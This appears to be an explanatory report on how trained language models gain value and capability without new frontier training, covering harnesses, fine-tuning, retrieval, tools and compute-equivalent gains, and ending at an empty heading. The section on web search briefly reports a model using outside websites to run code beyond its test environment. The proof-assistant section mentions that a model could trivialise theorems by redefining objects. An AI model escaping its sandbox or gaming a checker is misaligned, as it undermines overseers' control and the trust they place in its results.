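# How trained AI models keep gaining value without new frontier training

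## What a trained model is and what can change around it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images, and produces new text piece by piece. Companies create one by training it on a very large body of data, then build it into chatbots, programming assistants and other products. After training ends, engineers can still improve the software around the model, connect it to documents and tools, adapt it with a short additional training run, use its outputs to train a smaller model, or make it cheaper to run. At least some of this work could continue during a pause in frontier training, the kind that produces the most capable new models.

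### From weights to a product

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of a neural network influence one another. An algorithm compares the model's output with a target, adjusts the weights to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The developer can keep the resulting files private and sell access to the model, or publish them, which makes it an open-weight model. One example is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek put into service in September 2026. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the main network has 552 billion parameters, which are essentially its weights, and about 16 billion of them are used to produce each piece of output.

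Developers train models in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns general patterns of language, fact and code from a huge collection of data. Developers count text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

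Post-training then changes the same weights. Developers train the model on worked examples of the behaviour they want, and use reinforcement learning to reward good results, such as code that passes its tests. Most progress used to come from larger pre-training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

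Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Inference ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged, however many questions the model answers. A chatbot appears to remember what a user wrote ten minutes earlier because the surrounding software has put the earlier text back into the model's input. Providers usually charge for inference by the token, counting both input and output.

To compare models, researchers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 real software problems. A system passes a task if its fix satisfies the benchmark's tests, and its pass rate is the share of tasks it passes. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on 45 of the hardest tasks in this set with the same software. It passed 24 tasks in one run and 23 in the other. A difference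 of a point or two between systems may therefore be due to chance.

Hardly anyone uses a model in this bare form. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. In programming tools, the software around the model is called a harness (or scaffold) and has become a large piece of engineering in its own right. It controls what text the model receives, which tools the model can use and when it stops.

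*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harness handles a failing software test. The harness sends the model its instructions and the task. The model replies with a request to run the test, and the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model's later replies contain requests to read a file and then to edit one, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the harness stops it. Because the harness sends the entire history with every call, token counts climb quickly. If each of 20 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final conversation is 40,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 420,000 tokens of input in total. Providers often charge less for text they have already processed, but they still charge for it.

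A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and changing either can change the score. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives examples of each. In one simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%. With the older model GPT-4o, reported scores ranged from 23.2% in one harness to 38.8% in another. Different teams reported the GPT-4o scores for their own systems, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a harness contributes. But it does show why a rising score alone cannot establish that anyone has trained a better model.

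### Fixed weights, modified weights and new small models

People who talk about improving a model "after training" may have any of three things in mind.

In the strict sense, "fixed weights" means that the weights stay the same while the surroundings change, for example through new instructions, a search tool, a better harness or more computation per answer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is an unusually clear example. Its developers trained it to respond to a number between 1 and 100 that sets how thoroughly it should reason. Customers choose low, high or max, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100, and the same weights then produce shorter or longer reasoning at lower or higher cost.

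Changes of this kind can also make a product worse. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced complaints about its programming tool Claude Code to three product changes. One, made on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut long waits. The model seemed weaker to users, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the underlying weights were unaffected.

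A developer can also modify the weights slightly through fine-tuning, which continues training on a much smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. The fine-tuned model keeps most of what it learned in pre-training and becomes better at the chosen task. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

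The remaining possibility is to make a new, smaller model from an old one. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A good student retains much of the teacher's ability on the tasks it was trained on and costs less to run. Developers can also use distillation to merge models rather than shrink them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then using distillation to combine their skills in a single model.

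Davidson and colleagues group nearly all of this as "post-training enhancements". Their list includes asking a model to reason step by step, which doesn't change its weights. It also includes Toolformer, a model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, and a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations. The grouping suits their purpose of expressing each gain as the extra training compute that would have matched it. But it is too coarse for judging a limit on training, because a rule could easily allow a new harness and still count fine-tuning or distillation as training. Fine-tuning and distillation also overlap, since distilling into a small model that is already trained is a form of fine-tuning.

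Version names are a poor guide to how a model was improved. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a different architecture, about twice as many weights and its own pre-training run, even though the change from 4 to 4.1 suggests a minor update. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, it scored 74.2%, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor. That gain came from new large-scale training, so it falls outside all three kinds of improvement.

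### Capability and value

Capability is what a system can do, and a pass rate is one measure of it. Value is what that ability is worth to someone after costs. A system can gain a great deal of one and little of the other, so it helps to write the relation down. Let *p* be the chance that the system completes a task, *B* the benefit if it does, *L* the loss if it fails, and *c* the cost of running it once. The expected value of one attempt is

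*V* = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use an expression of the same form to model a worker who is deciding whether to hand a task to AI. Setting *V* to zero gives the break-even success rate, below which the attempt is not worth making:

*p*\* = (*L* + *c*) / (*B* + *L*)

In an invented example, a correct software repair is worth $50, a faulty one does $20 of damage, and each attempt costs $5. The break-even success rate is 25/70, or about 36%. At that rate, each success takes 2.8 attempts on average. The attempts cost $14 and the 1.8 failures do $36 of damage, which together equal the $50 gained from the correct repair.

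If the running cost falls to $1 and nothing else changes, the break-even success rate drops to 21/70, or 30%. A model that succeeds 33% of the time used to lose its owner about $1.90 per attempt and now earns about $2.10. The task has become worth giving to the model even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

The formula also implies that each extra percentage point of success is worth a hundredth of *B* + *L*, or 70 cents in this example. The $4 saving is therefore worth as much as raising the success rate by nearly six points. Extra computation that adds ten points is worth buying if it costs less than $7 per attempt.

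Lowering the running cost helps much less when failure is expensive. If *L* rises from $20 to $200, the break-even rate becomes 82% at a running cost of $5 and 80% at a running cost of $1. In such work, nearly all the improvement has to come from making the system more reliable or its mistakes less harmful.

Each kind of improvement acts mainly on particular terms:

| Improvement | Weights | Usual effect |
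|---|---|---|
| Better harness, retrieval of documents, tools | Fixed | Raises *p* on suitable tasks; *c* may go either way |
| More computation per answer | Fixed | Raises *p* and *c* together |
| Cheaper serving | Mostly fixed | Lowers *c* |
| Safeguards that contain or reverse mistakes | Fixed | Lower *L*, at some cost in *c* |
| Fine-tuning | Modified | Raises *p* on the chosen tasks |
| Distillation into a smaller model | New model | Lowers *c*; *p* usually ends up somewhat below the teacher's |

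Fine-tuning and distillation also have a one-off cost, which the developer has to spread over all later attempts. A $10,000 run adds $10 to the cost of each task if the model does a thousand tasks, and one cent if it does a million.

The effect on *c* can be hard to predict. Liu and Han compared three harnesses by running each model on the same tasks. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

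*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler measure, which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success to give the expected cost of one correct answer. An attempt that costs $5 and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $10. The measure works well when the user can recognise a wrong answer immediately and try again. It omits the damage from mistakes that nobody notices, which was the larger part of the cost in the software example.

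People can catch some of those mistakes by checking, and Huang and colleagues include this in their model. In their illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker catches four in five of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the combined success rate is 65% plus 35% × 0.8 × 75%, or 86%, which is higher than either rate alone. The cost of the worker's time for checking and redoing goes into *c*, and it can easily exceed the price of the tokens.

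In the same model, the worker and the employer may assign different values to *B* and *L*, and a worker who bears little of the loss has reason to check less as the AI gets better. Under some conditions, a better AI then leaves the employer worse off. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens in real workplaces, but it means that *V* can't be read directly from a benchmark score. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from studies of AI at work and calls for measuring benchmark capability, time saved on a task and value to the organisation separately. Workers tend to shift towards tasks that AI has made faster, so a large time saving on those tasks can produce a much smaller gain in output.

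### Two questions about a pause

During a pause, new frontier training stops and existing models stay in use. How much of the benefit of new models would people still get by using existing ones better, and how much capability would still be added?

The benefit question concerns *V*, summed over all the tasks that people give to AI. The capability question concerns *p*, especially on tasks that no system could do before, some of which are dangerous. Davidson and colleagues point out that post-training enhancements can increase both benefits and dangerous capabilities. They let businesses adapt models to their own work, but they could also produce an agent that writes phishing emails or connect a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. Someone who favours a pause would like most of the gains in benefit, but very little of the gains in capability, to be possible without new frontier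 training.

The two answers can differ because the same improvement is worth different amounts to different people. Suppose that a new harness raises the success rate on a type of computer intrusion from 2% to 12%. With the figures from the software example, the tool would still not be worth running for a company testing its own defences. An attacker who can fail repeatedly without penalty has an *L* close to zero. If *B* is $50 and *c* is $5, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of 10%, so the new harness makes the tool worth running.

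Lower prices can add to capability too. At $5 an attempt, a $5 budget buys one try with a 33% chance of success. At $1 an attempt, it buys five, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86% if the tries are independent and a test can identify a correct result. The true figure would be lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts are seldom fully independent. Capability would still rise somewhat during a pause that left the weights untouched but let prices fall.

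## Expressing improvements as equivalent training compute

If a prompt raises a mathematics score by ten points and a search tool raises a trivia score by ten points, they have not necessarily added the same amount of ability. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and some use different units. Question-answering tests usually measure the share of correct answers, while language-modelling tests often measure perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Points are also unequal within a single benchmark, because going from 94% to 95% removes a sixth of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth.

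In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed using training compute as a common unit for these improvements. Larger training runs tend to produce better scores on a wide range of benchmarks, so an improvement can be measured by how much larger the training run would have had to be to achieve the same result. They call this measure the compute-equivalent gain.

### How the calculation works

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the improvement.
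2. Measure the score *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* at which a model without the improvement would reach *p*\*.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, *C′*/*C*.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance on this score as much as using five times the training compute would have. The definition assumes that developers trained every model with the balance of model size and data that reaches its score with the least compute.

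Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with the improvement outscored a larger model without it, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. This ratio is a lower bound on the improvement's equivalent gain in training compute, because the larger model still scored lower.

Where they found no such pair, they sometimes estimated *C′* from the trend among unimproved models. In one case, researchers raised the score by 8 points by training a model to check each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. A model with roughly 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

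### Toolformer

The clearest worked case is *Toolformer* (2023), which taught GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters by Davidson and colleagues' count, to use five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. Its developers inserted tool calls into ordinary web text and kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on this text so that it learned to write such calls itself.

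They compared Toolformer with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and had no tools. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GPT-J | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 5.2 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| DATESET (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.9 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

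Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and training GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as much. The compute-equivalent gain on arithmetic, facts and dates is therefore above 20. Fine-tuning on about 262 million tokens took around 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.1% of GPT-J's original training compute.

GPT-3 stayed ahead of Toolformer on general-knowledge questions, but Toolformer beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model trained with about seven times as much compute, so its gain on those questions is above 7. It showed no consistent improvement on questions that required translation. The gain from a single round of fine-tuning therefore ranges from 1 (no improvement) to more than 20, depending on the task.

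Some of the "more than 20" results are weaker than they look. The date questions require today's date, which neither GPT-J nor GPT-3 had, and GPT-3 did worse than the much smaller GPT-J. No amount of extra training would supply the date, so *C′* doesn't exist and the 20 reflects only the size of the model chosen for comparison. On the factual benchmarks, Toolformer sent 98% of the questions to its question-answering system, which is itself a trained language model, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train it.

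The evidence for the arithmetic result is stronger. On ASDiv, another set of arithmetic problems, Toolformer scored 14.8% with its tools switched off and 40.4% with them on, compared with 14.0% for GPT-3. Fine-tuning alone roughly doubled GPT-J's score of 7.5%, but most of the gain came from the calculator.

### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. They recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people searching, following links and quoting passages, and trained models of three sizes to imitate them. Davidson and colleagues found that using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than moving from the 13-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter one. That makes the gain equivalent to about 13 times as much training compute, from fine-tuning that used about 0.01% of the original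 training compute.

Nakano and colleagues report trends that agree with this. Each doubling of the demonstrations added about 0.13 to their quality score, and each doubling of model size added about 0.09. Eight times the demonstrations is three doublings, worth 0.39, while the step from 13 to 175 billion parameters is 3.75 doublings, worth 0.34. But both models in this comparison could browse, so the factor of 13 measures the value of more demonstrations and not what the browser added.

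A much larger figure, above 220, comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. WebGPT wrote several answers to each question, and a separately trained scoring model chose the best. This combination improved the smallest model, with 760 million parameters, more than scaling it up to 175 billion parameters did. However, plain GPT-3's share of truthful and informative answers did not rise with size. When extra size doesn't help, the calculated gain can be limited only by the size of the largest model available for comparison.

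### Results and costs

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The table gives the main results, with the one-time compute for each technique as a share of the original training compute and the compute per answer as a multiple of what it was before.

| Type | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
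| Tools | Toolformer | 1 to >20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Tools | WebGPT | >13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Retrieval | Looking up similar text while predicting | About 1 to 43 | <3.3% | <1.1× |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | 2 to >26 | None | 5–50× |
| Prompting | Reasoning step by step | >9 on several benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Harness | LATS, which searches through many attempts | >10 on programming | None | 80× |
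| Choosing answers | A trained checker picks the best of 100 | >26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Training data | Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | 5 to >67 | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training data | Imitating a stronger model's explanations | 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training data | InstructGPT, tuned on human examples and ratings | 1 to >3,900 | 0.3% | Unchanged |

The prompting and harness techniques in these examples had no one-time cost because they didn't change the model's weights, but they all made each answer at least five times as expensive.

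The stated requirements cover only computation. The step-by-step checker also needed 800,000 human judgments, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each. The computation needed to run WebGPT is "unchanged" only relative to another browsing model. WebGPT could take up to 100 actions before writing an answer, so it needed more computation than a model that answered directly.

### What the unit leaves uncertain

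The figures are stated as lower bounds, but they can be too high. For step-by-step reasoning, Davidson and colleagues used results from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher, making the estimated gain smaller. When they repeated the estimate with another family of models, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger plain model scored below the smaller one, so the method gave a meaningless answer. The new benchmarks also involved less mathematics, which may explain part of the drop.

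Extrapolation can produce very high estimates. A straight-line trend gave a gain of 1.2 million on MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, for fine-tuning on scientific papers combined with a majority vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues themselves consider some of these estimates implausible. Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique does best.

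A high gain on one benchmark rarely carries over to all the others, whereas extra pre-training usually helps on all of them. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 is based on how often people preferred its responses, which its developers trained it to improve, and it gained nothing on many other language benchmarks. Some harnesses also let a model do things that no model can do alone, such as running laboratory equipment, so there is no score without the harness to compare with.

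The gains from different techniques also can't simply be multiplied together. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from stacking techniques but had too little data to measure them, though one of their cases offers some evidence. The developers of AlphaCode, a programming system, added six changes to one model in sequence, and its solve rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the changes lowered the rate slightly when added.

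The gain can also change with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), where a newer method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match an older method trained with *C*. The paper deals with pre-training, but it shows how much scale can matter. It compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The research organisation Epoch AI recounts this comparison in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, giving the Transformer's advantage as 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

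Several techniques did little for small models. In the *Toolformer* experiments, models with 124 and 355 million parameters scored about the same with most tools as without them, and the benefit appeared only at around 775 million. Step-by-step reasoning and solved examples in the prompt also helped larger models more. Davidson and colleagues inferred that still larger models would make new techniques usable. If so, a pause also holds back some improvements that nobody has tried yet. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this kind of dependence directly by varying the compute for pre-training and for reinforcement learning separately, and derived a scaling law for how the amount of pre-training changes a model's later gains from reinforcement learning.

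### Measurements on newer models

The 2023 table is now mostly out of date. Developers have since trained models to reason in steps without a special prompt, so the unimproved model that the calculation starts from has become hard to find. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open-weight models wrote long answers a third of the time even when told to show no working. When asked to reason, the most accurate of the 36 models they tested scored 2.7 points higher than when asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer directly.

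In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI applied the unit to this built-in reasoning by comparing OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9 times. Other pairs of models and benchmarks gave gains from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The improvement probably required less than 20% more training compute.

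How much of that gain needed new training matters for a pause. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and attributed roughly equal shares to the reasoning training and to the longer thinking. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3. The longer thinking needed no further change to the weights, but it made the output 10 to 20 times longer. These estimates rely on guesses about which model was built from which, and roughly a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

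Estimates of algorithmic progress in general are much larger. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025, with post-training included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar measurement on a single estimated capability scale, which avoids relying on any one benchmark. Both compare newly trained models with older ones, so their figures include gains from better data and better pre-training designs. They don't measure how much an existing model would gain during a pause.

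Research on harnesses now mostly measures improvements in units other than training compute. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used a public leaderboard that records the accuracy and cost of 18 models, often in more than one harness. In the best cases, switching from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. After the researchers controlled for price and benchmark, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model.

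However, a harness's compute-equivalent gain depends on the model. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, one specialised harness helped some models and harmed others. The comparisons also depend on the general-purpose harness used as the baseline, and developers may have fitted the specialised harnesses too closely to their benchmarks.

In a more controlled test, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) ran one agent on three benchmarks with the same two nearly identical prompts, one of which added a "stop-and-report" instruction. Adding the instruction raised the average score in all four ARC-AGI-3 set-ups and in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, while the changes on Terminal-Bench were small and mixed. The instruction also increased token use, and the researchers could not tell whether harnesses help mainly by using information better or by using more computation.

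A harness may be able to do the work of a larger model because a model can be large enough to carry out each step of a procedure but too small to carry out the whole procedure at once. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) offers this as one explanation for its results. The researchers tried to train a model to reproduce by itself what a harness achieved by calling a model repeatedly. Neither changing the amount and mix of training data nor training for longer closed the gap in the settings they tested.

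## Retrieval and tools

A model with fixed weights can still use information it never learned if that information is added to its input. In retrieval, software finds relevant text and adds it to the question. With tools, the model can also request a calculation, a web search or a mouse click and then read the result.

### How retrieval works

A retrieval system first cuts its documents into passages and builds an index of them. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. An embedding index uses a separate neural network to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

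When a question arrives, the system scores the passages against it. BM25, the standard keyword method, raises a passage's score for each word it shares with the question, though repeats of a word add less and less, and it lowers the score of longer passages. An embedding search picks the passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's, so it can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction".

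Many systems combine the two. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) gave each document 1/(60 + *r*) points for ranking in position *r* on a list and added the points from both lists. A document that ranks first on one list and tenth on the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.031. It beats a document that ranks first on one list but is missing from the other, which scores about 0.016.

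The software then places the best few passages, often five, in front of the question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. Someone can update the system's information just by replacing a document.

Retrieval can make a large difference when the model doesn't know the answer. *CUE-R* (2026) tested Qwen-3 8B, a small open-weight model, on 200 questions that require combining several facts. The model answered 22% correctly without retrieval and 58% with it. A larger model can't always replace retrieval. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used questions about the fictional world Aventuria. Without retrieval, two models of different sizes both scored close to the minimum. Both made up answers, though the larger one used names from elsewhere in Aventuria.

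### Where retrieval fails

The system may fetch a passage that is wrong. *RAGStress* (2026) corrupted the documents behind 700 general-knowledge questions in several ways and tested five models, without warning them that the text might be unreliable. The main effects on accuracy ranged from 10 to 71 percentage points.

A passage can also be correct but unhelpful. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with and without solved examples retrieved from a collection of at least 500,000 mathematics problems. The models averaged 34.1% without retrieval, 34.4% with the closest example by embedding search and 38.1% with the closest five. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 mini lost 4.3 points with one example and half a point with five, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points with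 five.

Retrieving good passages sometimes barely improves a model's answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open-weight models on ten sets of medical questions, and retrieval typically changed the scores by only one or two points. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82.8% without retrieval to 80.9% with research abstracts and 77.3% with online exchanges between patients and doctors. The researchers attribute the weak results to the models' limited ability to use the evidence. Another possible reason is that many of these questions test standard medicine, which the models had largely learned in training.

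Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but it also makes the input longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs lowered the accuracy of most models it tested, even when the evidence appeared right before the question.

Irrelevant text in the input hurts some newer models more than others. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested four models on questions about a few facts scattered through unrelated prose. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length while keeping every relevant fact raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.6% to 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 32.5% to 42.9%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained less than two points, which could be due to chance. Cutting the same amount from the middle, without regard to relevance, lowered GPT-5.5's score from 92.1%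 to 30.8%. For the strongest models, at least on tests like this one, missing a relevant passage now does much more harm than including irrelevant ones.

### How a tool call works

1. The harness puts a description of each tool into the model's input, with its name, its purpose and the information it needs.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example the tool name "search" with the query "otters".
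3. The harness reads the request and runs the tool. It can also refuse, or ask the user for permission first.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

Developers train models to write requests to tools, as in the Toolformer experiments, which used five tools. Current models can usually use a tool from its description alone, so engineers can connect them to tools built after their training ended.

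Each connection between an application and a service used to need its own software. Connecting each of ten applications to the same twenty services could take 200 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 30. The most widely used standard is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) describes its parts. The application that runs the model, called the host, passes a tool request to a client, which sends it in the standard format to a server. The server runs the tool and returns the result by the same route.

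In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers released a version in which every request includes all the information needed to handle it, so any copy of a server can respond. Their announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase within the year. Automated systems account for many software downloads, so the figure doesn't show how many people benefit, but it shows that connections to existing models are spreading quickly.

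### Code, web search and screen control

With a code tool, the model writes a short program and the harness runs it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for the same models with and without such a tool. In one test, models read values from 100 specialised charts, such as contour maps and survival curves. In another, they wrote code to reproduce a mechanical part from pictures of it, and were scored from 0 to 1 on how much the two shapes overlapped. With tools, the models could run code on the images and crop them. All scores are averages of five runs.

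| Model | Charts, no tools | Charts, with tools | Parts, no tools | Parts, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 0.376 | 0.675 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 0.437 | 0.843 |

Tools more than doubled every score on charts and shrank the gap between the best and worst model from 13 points to about 3. Anthropic also found that letting a model manipulate the image with code could be much cheaper than having it think longer.

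New training has since closed part of the gap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 73.4% on the same chart test without tools. The older Opus 5 reached 83.0% with tools, so on this task adding a tool raised the score more than several rounds of new models did. But the tool helped only because Opus 5 had already learned to program well.

Tools add little when a model already scores close to the maximum. On 49 research-level mathematics problems, they raised the score of the unrestricted version of Fable 5.1 from 91.3% to 93.9%.

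Web search is retrieval from a collection that nobody has checked. The model writes its own queries and chooses which pages to open, much as WebGPT did. Web search makes benchmark scores harder to trust because the answers may be online. When Anthropic tests its models with web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it blocks pages known to discuss the test and marks an answer wrong if the model appears to have found it on such a page. Anthropic also restricts which web addresses the model can open, after finding in internal testing that a model could use outside websites to run its own code beyond the test environment.

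For screen control, the harness sends the model a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click, and the harness carries it out and sends a new screenshot. This is slower than a direct connection but works with software that has no connector. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, a benchmark of computer use, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Agents can use both methods, and *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tests them with screen control and Model Context Protocol tools together.

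### Proof assistants and test suites

Some tools check the model's work. A test suite runs a program on prepared cases and reports which ones fail. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every logical step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. In the value formula from the first section, a checker raises *p*, because the model can correct its mistakes, and lowers *L*, because fewer mistakes reach the user.

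In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this feedback contributes. The model receives ordinary written proofs of 341 theorems from advanced mathematics and has to turn each into a proof that Lean accepts, often after building definitions and intermediate results that Lean's library lacks. On 72 of the theorems, the researchers removed tools one at a time, with a budget of $200 per theorem.

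With all tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 theorems in each of three runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 36 to 38. Removing the library's search tool made little difference, with the models solving 44 and 35, probably because they could still search the library's files directly. When the researchers removed both ways of getting feedback from Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1. Most of the ability the benchmark measures therefore depends on seeing and fixing errors.

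The loss is smaller on other tests. *OProver* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model built for theorem proving. Without repeated feedback, its pass rate fell from 31.9% to 22.4% on university mathematics and from 91.8% to 87.7% on competition problems. It still made 32 attempts at each problem, and the proofs may have needed less new groundwork. Removing retrieval as well lowered the pass rates by less than removing feedback had. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) likewise found that feedback and memory helped more than search tools.

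A test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, and Lean can certify a proof of a statement that doesn't express what the mathematician meant. Arnal and colleagues had experts review each statement. They also checked the final proofs in a separate environment, because a model could otherwise make a theorem trivial by redefining the objects in it.

### How a frozen model ages

A model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff in June, so it was at least two months out of date at release. During a pause, this gap would keep growing.

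*TiEBe* (2025) asked models about notable world events. Their accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, around their cutoffs. Most models also refused to answer more often. *TiC-LM* (2025) cites earlier work that found a similar decline on Wikipedia, research papers and code documentation. The speed of decline varies by subject, and was faster for models adapted to news than for models adapted to food reviews.

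A model trained before a software library was updated may call a function that has since been renamed, but a test will often expose the mistake. Law has no equivalent test, and a confident answer based on a repealed rule looks just like a correct one.

It is hard to measure how fast a model's knowledge ages. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions about research papers and found no decline in performance after the cutoff in eight leading models over 26 months. When the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, performance did decline. Rewording programming problems also removed a known decline, so some apparent ageing may only mean that a model had seen the older problems in training.

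A model may also be wrong about today's date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives the example of Google's Nano Banana, which placed December 2024 in the future although its cutoff was June 2025. A harness can correct this error by including the date in the input.

### How much retrieval repairs

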